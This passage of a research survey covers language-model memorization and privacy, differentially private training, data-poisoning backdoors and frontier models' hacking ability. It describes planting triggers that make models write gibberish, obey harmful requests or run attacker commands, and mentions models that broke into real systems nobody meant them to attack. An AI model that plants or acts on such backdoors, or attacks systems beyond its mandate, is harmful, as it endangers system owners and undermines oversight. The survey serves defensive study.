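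Membership inference got harder in the same way. In this attack, the attacker guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. On a scale where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means no mistakes, the attack scored 0.96 against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 million training passages. With 171 million passages it scored 0.55, although the model still had only about seven training tokens per parameter. Today's models have at least a hundred, so the fitted curve predicts that the attack will fail on an average passage. It may still work on an unusual one, and it scored 0.97 on some models from which the researchers could not extract a single passage.

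Whether larger models make an ordinary passage less safe therefore depends on how fast the training data grow. Under the 2020 scaling rule, a model eight times as large needed about five times as much data, which left 1.6 times as many parameters per token. Developers later settled on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would keep that ratio constant as models grow. Many now use far more data, including the Llama model, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

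The best evidence on larger models comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of models built to study memorization. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted invented biographies, chat logs, book passages and test questions into some of the training sets, choosing at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This let them separate the effect of repetition from any differences in how easy the texts were to memorize.

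The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and needed fewer repetitions to do so. This is the clearest support for the claim that larger models leak more. But the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized nearly every kind of inserted text less than those trained on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole dataset.

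A text that appears only once in the training data is fairly safe from simple attacks. Four attacks were tested on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, to see how well they could tell biographies inserted into its training data from ones left out. Given one of each, the best attack would rank the inserted one higher 57% of the time if it had appeared once, where guessing gives 50%. The figure rose to 69% at 4 copies and 90% at 16, and at 64 the attack made practically no mistakes. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less data, an attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover the missing details with close to 100% accuracy if it had appeared 16 times. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

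How much a model leaked also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. The researchers trained six 1-billion-parameter models on the texts during only part of the training. A model trained on them in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them in the last quarter leaked more than a model trained on them throughout.

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data with other text and placing them early in training. Dilution helps a person only if the added text does not repeat the same information. If someone's address is on twenty data brokers' websites, a larger crawl of the web may bring in more copies of it, along with more people's data. Placing sensitive data early requires a developer to know which data are sensitive, and a developer who knew that could usually leave them out. Developers often do the reverse, training the model on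 public web pages first and fine-tuning it on customers' conversations or a hospital's records at the end, when it is most likely to memorize them.

### Names in hospital reports

Fine-tuning is also where the link between model size and leakage is weakest. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports to write follow-up treatment plans, a task that did not require anyone's name. They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a report, plus the name's first letter, and counted how often it supplied the correct name. The table gives these counts, with the number of different names in brackets.

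| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

In both the Llama and Gemma families, the larger models supplied more distinct names than the smaller ones after fine-tuning. But they also did so before fine-tuning, when they had presumably never seen these private reports. Their correct answers at that stage must have been guesses, perhaps of common names or of names that the preceding text gave away. Fine-tuning raised the count in the smallest model of each family and lowered it in the largest. Anyone who tested only the fine-tuned models would therefore have mistaken better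 guessing for better memory. The counts are small, though, and other ways of scoring the same models gave different patterns.

Szep and colleagues also found that repetition poorly predicted which names they could extract. For the smallest Llama, the number of times a name occurred in the reports explained only 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. This doesn't contradict the Hubble result. Some of the most frequent names in the hospital reports were in page headers, which had nothing to do with the task, and the model hardly learned them. More copies of the same text do make memorization more likely, but a developer can't find the names at risk just by counting how often each one occurs.

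A model's design also affects how much personal data it leaks. Most language models write one token at a time, while a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, sometimes many at once. Luo and colleagues tested both kinds on the same task, completing personal information, and found that the diffusion models leaked substantially less. They leaked more when they filled in fewer blanks per pass, which is closer to writing one token at a time.

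### Harm without copied text

A model that correctly guesses a private fact can expose someone as badly as one that repeats a memorized sentence. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that privacy harm often comes from a chain of events in which no single step looks wrong. In their example, someone tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest later repeats it to the first person's employer. The paper calls such a harm compositional if each step is lawful on its own, the harm depends on every step, and the outcome breaks the rules of the setting in which the person first shared the information.

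The main example concerns a cancer survivor in a country where people don't have to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature keeps a note. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons. The survivor sends it, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk, even though the insurer never had access to the chatbot and nobody copied a record.

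KC and colleagues argue that whether the chatbot had already gone wrong when it used something it was told in confidence to fill in a form depends on how data protection law defines the purpose of the notes. Their argument is legal and ethical, without experiments, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are. It does show that a limit on model size would help little here, because the chatbot's notes are in a separate file, outside the model's parameters, and a small model can read them as easily as a large one.

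Facts that a model infers from its training data are harder to extract. Some of the chat logs that Wei and colleagues inserted came from invented users whose hobbies and circumstances were implied by their chats but never listed. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models picked the right description about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less data picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. These models are weak by current standards, and a more capable one would probably do better, because inferring someone's illness from a career break takes much the same skill as any other inference from incomplete evidence.

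### Removing duplicates, filtering and later repairs

The easiest protection is to remove duplicates before training. The web-text experiment above suggests that this works well, since extraction did no better than guessing once the researchers removed every repeated passage and used enough data. But the same personal information often appears in different words, and a program that deletes only identical passages would miss these rewordings. Wei and colleagues trained further models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, and the personal details were still recoverable. At high levels of repetition, an attacker who knew only a name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings than against the one trained on exact copies.

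Developers also filter their data. Google removes certain personal information and other sensitive text before training its Gemma models. In tests reported in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), every Gemma model trained without differential privacy still reproduced some of its training data. The newer models reproduced less, which the researchers attribute to changes in the models' design and training. Ordinary engineering can therefore reduce memorization considerably, but it offers no formal guarantee. A filter can catch only what its makers designed it to recognize, and as El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected, nobody knows how to build one that reliably judges what people want kept private.

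Repairs after training are less precise. Wei and colleagues tried three "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a finished model forget chosen texts, but all three also damaged the model's knowledge of similar texts it was supposed to keep. Szep and colleagues had more success with training that rewards a model for masking names. This training gave more consistent results than differential privacy, though differential privacy achieved the largest reduction of any method they tried, cutting one measure of leaked names in the discharge reports by more than 60%.

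### How private training works

Private training limits what a model can learn from any one example. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Like ordinary training, it averages the gradients of a batch of examples (the parameter changes that would make the model fit each example better), but it adds two operations.

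The program first clips each gradient, which means shortening it if it is longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). However strange an example is, it can't pull the model further than that. The program then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}(g_n) + \bar{\sigma}\,z$$

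Here *g_n* is the gradient of example *n*, *B* is the number of examples in the batch, and *z* is a list of *d* random numbers, one for each parameter. σ̄ sets the amount of noise. If σ̄ is large enough compared with 1/*B*, the most that one example can contribute, an observer can hardly tell whether that example was in the batch.

As in Theorem 1, noise is added to every parameter, so larger models receive more of it in total. Developers cope by using large batches. For VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, Google used batches of about 518,000 examples, and the noise in each parameter was about 0.0000012 of the clipping limit. Over a billion parameters, this adds up to a vector about 0.04 times as long as the limit, which is tolerable. If the same noise were spread over a batch of only 1,000 examples, the vector would be about 19 times as long as the limit and would drown out the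 real signal.

Large batches need a lot of computation and data from many people. To find out how much, McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and fitted curves to the results. They found that the best size for a private model is usually at least ten times smaller than for an ordinary model trained with the same compute. At 10²² FLOP, the best size is around 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. A private model also needs between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20.

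Extra compute eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, there was little to gain beyond about 10²⁰ FLOP and 114 million parameters. The suggested settings for training a billion-parameter model well are data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOP. In both examples, the best model has about one parameter per person. This is close to the condition under which, in the averaging problem of Theorem 1, privacy adds little error beyond ordinary sampling error. Two examples don't establish a law, and the best size also depends on ε and the compute available. But they suggest that El-Mhamdi and colleagues' rule about users and parameters is a fair guide to what is worth training, even though it is too strict as a limit on what is possible.

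A privacy guarantee of ε = 1,000 is too weak to give meaningful formal protection against membership inference. Even so, the best ratio of tokens to parameters at that level behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for a model trained without differential privacy.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma is the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. No larger one seems to have followed in 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only model it mentions that was trained privately from scratch. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, so models trained privately from scratch are still far smaller than the largest models.

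Google trained VaultGemma with ε of at most 2 on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 518,000 sequences each, or about 53 trillion tokens, which is about four passes through the data. By the usual estimate, this took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the passage. They counted a passage as memorized if the continuation was identical or differed by at most 10%. They found no memorized passages. This is strong evidence that private training prevents verbatim copying, though the test would not have detected facts the model could state in other words.

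The model is considerably weaker than its ordinary counterpart. The table compares its percentage scores with those of Gemma 3, which is the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
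| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no score |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Part of the gap is due to Gemma 3's newer design. But VaultGemma's results fit Feldman's argument. It does nearly as well as Gemma 3 on social common sense, which thousands of texts illustrate, and much worse on trivia, which depends on particular facts that may appear in only a few texts.

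A model that has not learned a fact may make one up. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2, which was too old to have seen any of these articles, scored 39.1%. The noise added during private training seems to spread the model's predictions over more possible words, which makes a wrong one more likely. Human judges who checked a related set of private and ordinary models also found more unsupported claims in the private ones.

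This result is mixed for personal data. A private model is unlikely to give a stalker someone's real address, but it may make up an address where someone else lives.

### Protecting a record or protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and a person may have written thousands of documents. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

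Repetition weakens such a guarantee. In the earlier example, five emails mention an illness, and each is protected with ε = 3. Each email contributes a factor of up to *e*³, or about 20, and the five factors multiply to *e*¹⁵, about 3.3 million. (The small allowance δ also grows.) If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such emails were in the data, the guarantee would prevent the model from raising that estimate above about 2% if there were only one email, but would allow an estimate above 99.9% with five. By the same arithmetic, a document that Google sampled seven times has a combined ε of 14, which guarantees almost no protection.

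This is the worst case, and real leaks are probably much smaller. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, and varied how often each one appeared. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. With ε = 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in all. However, the researchers used a small model and only five facts for each level of repetition, and they tested only whether the model could complete the sentence. As the membership tests showed, an attacker may be able to tell that a text was in the training data even when the model can't recite it. The experiment therefore suggests that the worst case is unlikely, but a hospital could hardly rely on it as a guarantee.

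The sounder solution is to protect everything a person has written as a single unit. The program combines all of one user's text in a batch, clips the combined gradient, and adds enough noise to hide the whole user. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that this user-level protection may be necessary, and their curves still apply if *N* is the number of people rather than records. But protecting whole users makes the task much harder. VaultGemma's dataset has roughly 13 billion sequences. If 100 million people had written them, *N* would fall to 100 million, and at ε = 1 the best private model would have only about 100 million parameters. A developer would also have to know who wrote what, which is feasible for a company with user accounts but often impossible for text from the open web.

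User-level protection still doesn't cover the case El-Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out, in which other people reveal someone's secret. Suppose 300 friends share an appeal to pay for a man's leukaemia treatment. Removing any one friend's posts leaves those of 299 others, so a model can learn of his illness without breaking its guarantee to any of them. The man may have posted nothing himself. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many people have said, because otherwise the model could not learn facts such as the capital of France, and it does not distinguish those facts from private ones that many people repeat. To protect the man, a developer would have to group the data by the people they describe, which again requires a program that can recognize personal information in other people's words.

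A model can also expose someone through general knowledge. If it learns from thousands of patients that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for HIV, it can infer that anyone who mentions taking it has HIV. The inference would be the same if the developer had left that person's data out of training, so it does not count as a leak under differential privacy.

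## Are larger models easier to corrupt through their training data?

Larger models are no harder to corrupt through their training data than smaller ones, and in most comparisons they are easier. In experiments published since 2025, the success of an attack depended mostly on the number of planted documents, and the number needed hardly rose with the size of the dataset. Until then, researchers who studied data poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, scale would protect a model because the attacker would have to plant more text as the dataset grew.

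### About 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter at each size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places.

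The documents taught the models a simple backdoor: writing gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many documents an attacker would have needed under the old assumption. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a much larger model, but nobody tested it.

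| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 1 trillion (untested) | 20 trillion | 0.000002% | 12 million |

Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this second attack.

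Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Making a model produce gibberish is also fairly harmless. In their experiments, model size did not change the number of poisoned documents required. They argue that this makes attacks easier in practice, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

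### Why a limit based on shares misses this

Theorem 2, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues use to limit how well a system can resist malicious users, depends on the fraction of users who are malicious. If 1.6 millionths of the contributions are poisoned, as in the 13-billion-parameter model, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker can cause an error of at least about 1.6 millionths of the longest allowed vector. Adding clean data shrinks that figure. The theorem gives a minimum for the worst case, so the experiments do not contradict it, but anyone who used it as a forecast would have expected larger datasets to be safer.

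The theorem is about a single average, while training takes a great many averages and adds up the results. Suppose each batch contains *B* documents, and the program moves the parameters by η times the average of their vectors. A poisoned document with the vector *g* then moves them by η*g*/*B*. If *f* such documents all push the same way, their total push is

$$\frac{f\,\eta\,g}{B}.$$

The size of the dataset does not appear in this calculation. Clean documents make training longer, but they undo the push only if they push the model the other way, which ordinary text rarely does because it rarely contains the trigger. This is a simplification, because *g* changes as the model learns and developers often use larger batches for larger models. The theorem also adds up errors over all the parameters, whereas a backdoor only has to change the model's answer to one unusual kind of input.

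The other poisoning formula that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite, |*D*|/*d* (training examples divided by parameters), fits the results of Souly and colleagues better. When data and parameters grow in proportion, this ratio stays constant, as did the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. But the formula also implies that doubling the data for a given model doubles the number needed, and Souly and colleagues saw no such effect.

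Memorization behaves differently. Wei and colleagues found that adding other text did make a model less likely to memorize an inserted biography. One likely reason is that thousands of other biographies give different birthplaces and jobs after much the same words, while no other text gives a different continuation for a phrase that occurs only in the poison.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to name birds. In 600 examples, a user called Michael received outdated bird names. Training on such names can make a model talk like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too, but after these 600 examples, this model did so in only 8% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern names, the rate for Michael rose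 to 72%, while the rate for everyone else stayed low.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with the task or with the name Michael. The clean examples contain the same task without those answers, so a model trained on both sets learns to associate the old-fashioned answers with the name. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone may therefore find nothing wrong.

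### When only the model grows

Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the dataset together. Other researchers have kept the data fixed to isolate the effect of model size.

In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 100 were harmful. Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data in two of the three tests, answering harmful questions and adopting a political bias. In the third, a backdoor that made the model write insecure code in a certain year, the trend pointed the same way but could have been chance. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour, possibly because the smallest was unusually vulnerable. A smaller study, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate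 Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), also found a stronger effect in a model with 3 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion.

These were fine-tuning experiments, in which the attacker's examples come last in training and make up a fairly large share of the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the harder case that Souly and colleagues had left open in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was poison, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts.

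| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in normal use | Rare trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were clearly at greater risk in these tests. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but a trillion-parameter model is hundreds of times larger than any they tested.

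The threat depends partly on how much poison an attack needs. In this experiment, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model, and the researchers did not try the more effective trigger at that level. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a very simple behaviour. Teaching a model a harmful action can take more, even in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach an agent with 4 billion parameters to misuse its software tools on a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

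An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a typical training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. Placing 500,000 documents would take about 385 million pages. The public evidence therefore supports the claims that a few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor and that a far larger campaign can plant a dangerous one. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can make a finished agent reliably do serious harm.

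### How poison affects ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing various shares of poison. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size, using perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

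$$\text{damage} \approx C\,r^{a},$$

where *r* is the share of poison. At the end of the planned training, both *C* and *a* were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the poison gets rarer. Suppose that *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.8 for a small model, and *C* = 2 and *a* = 1.2 for a large one. (These numbers are invented.) If half the data were poison, the large model would suffer about 50% more damage, but at a share of 1% it would suffer only about a third as much. Size can therefore raise or lower this kind of risk, depending on the amount of poison.

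Surprisingly, the measured values of *a* were not whole numbers. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, so if a little poison shifts it by a distance proportional to *r*, its loss should rise in proportion to *r*², just as a ball moved slightly from the bottom of a bowl hardly rises at first. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss depends smoothly enough on *r*. They suggest that language behaves differently because rare examples carry much of the information. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of poison but loses some of that information.

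They worked this out exactly for a simpler problem, a form of regression in which the chance of an example being larger than *t* is *t*^(−*q*). The result depends on how the number of dimensions compares with the number of examples:

- If the two stay in a fixed proportion as the poison becomes rarer, the damage is proportional to *r*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).
- If there are far more examples than dimensions, it is proportional to *r*^(2−2/*q*).

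With *q* = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data are limited and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. When there are few examples per dimension, a single poisoned example can dominate, but many clean examples would outweigh it. In this theory, a model becomes more fragile if it grows faster than its data (for *q* above about 1.24), but not if it grows in step with its data.

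Halder and colleagues need several unproved assumptions to extend their result from this regression to language models. Their measure also does not capture backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a model can carry a dangerous backdoor without any loss of ordinary performance.

### Can size make a model more robust?

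Some mathematicians have argued that models need to be large in order to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model that has to fit *n* training examples, each described by *m* numbers, such as the pixels of a picture. About *n* parameters are enough, just as *n* equations can usually be solved with *n* unknowns. But the result may be so jagged that changing a few pixels slightly turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The Lipschitz constant *L* measures this jaggedness as the most that the output can change for a given small change in the input. Apart from constants and logarithms, Bubeck and Sellke prove that

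$$L \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n\,m}{d}},$$

where *d* is the number of parameters, as before. To keep *L* close to 1, a model needs about *nm* parameters, or *m* times as many as it needs merely to fit the data.

The proof works by counting. When *m* is large, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all typical inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that are partly random. The chance that a given function with constant *L* fits all *n* examples is at most about *e*^(−*nm*/*L*²). A model with *d* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*d* noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, *d* must be at least about *nm*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula above.

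The theorem requires inputs that are spread out as this argument assumes (a property called isoperimetry), parameters of limited size, and some randomness in the labels. The model must also fit the data closely enough to learn part of that randomness, so the theorem may not apply if a developer stops training earlier.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with experiments on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Adjusted for correlations between neighbouring pixels, the formula implies that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on slightly altered pictures jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the formula implies 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any model trained to be robust on ImageNet had at the time. The researchers call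 these comparisons highly speculative.

Later work has weakened the case for size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that so many parameters may be unnecessary when the inputs are spread out differently. Its general lower limit on how jagged a model must be does not depend on the number of parameters. The limit is of the order of *n*^(1/*m*), where *n* is the number of examples and *m* is their effective dimension. For 14 million pictures with 40 effective dimensions, it is about 1.5. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connected smoothness with accuracy on new, slightly altered inputs, a question that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. But it too proved only how jagged a model must be, not that larger models do better. In tests on language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger ones did not consistently resist hostile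 inputs better unless developers had trained them to. With such training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute.

More importantly for poisoning, the law concerns changes to the input of a finished model and takes the training data as given. If an attacker has planted a false label, a model that fits it smoothly will also give false answers for similar inputs. The law gives no reason to expect a larger model to ignore the label.

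### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to train only on text that someone has checked. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect this to make models much less accurate, because so little text has been checked. At one token per word and 20 tokens per parameter, the 4 billion words of English Wikipedia would be enough to train a model with only about 200 million parameters. All the world's books would be enough for about 500 billion parameters, but if checking a book took ten hours, checking 100 million books would take 500,000 working years. Even a reputable source can be wrong or open to attack. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

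Keeping a record of where each document came from takes fewer resources. It lets a developer give less weight to anonymous pages, as Hu and colleagues suggest, and find everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious. But giving anonymous pages less weight means the model learns less from people who write anonymously, including patients with rare diseases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that systems for proving where content came from depend on cooperation between institutions that does not yet exist.

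Filters have to find very few poisoned documents among a great many clean ones. At the average length of the poisoned documents, 260 billion tokens is about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of the clean ones would throw away 1.5 million documents to find 250 poisoned ones. If it caught 99% of the poison, an attacker could still get 250 documents through by planting 25,000. Having to plant a hundred times as many documents would stop some attackers but probably not a government. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments did not lower the quality scores that existing filters give to pages. Hu and colleagues wrote most of their successful poison as ordinary prose, which leaves few signs for a filter to detect.

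Differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee against 250 poisoned records, because an ε of 2 for one record becomes an ε of 500 for all 250. The actual protection may be much better, as Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with invented facts suggests, but that experiment did not involve an attacker. Private training would also reduce accuracy, as it did for VaultGemma.

Developers cannot be sure that their data are clean, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. A developer can run the agent in a closed environment, give it access only to what it needs, or require a person to approve risky commands. The detector in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in its test, but it flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones and took about half a second per call. For an agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day, it would raise about 17 false alarms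 and add nearly nine minutes of delay. Such checks work whatever the trigger is, but they cannot catch a backdoor that only changes what a model says, such as a biased answer to a voter's question.

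## What security risks come from what the most capable models can do?

The most capable models can break into simulated company networks without human help, and in 2026 several of them broke into real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. The main security argument for slowing down is now that models are getting better at attacking computers faster than developers are learning to contain the models and guard their weights, and perhaps faster than everyone else can fix vulnerable software.

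Tests leave little doubt that the models' cybersecurity skills are growing quickly, and the incidents of 2026 showed that containment was poor. The case for slowing down is weakest on defence, because by November software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

### How well models can attack a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate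 to 4.7 months. If models could handle one-hour tasks, then a year later they would handle tasks of almost three hours at the slower rate, or almost six hours at the faster one.

Two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours. The test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The estimates are rough, since there are only six long tasks and AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the set. But AISI also limited how much text the models could use on each task, and without that limit, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a figure.

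AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but the network was small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no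 security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Finding flaws in real products is harder. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The table gives success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
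| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks, from planning to finish | 27% | 59% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Still, the newer model scored at least twice as high as the older one in every row except the elite one, where neither solved any tasks.

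The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that the results of Mythos and GPT-5.5 reflect a sudden jump in capability. If the forum is right, further progress should be easier to predict, but not necessarily slower.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

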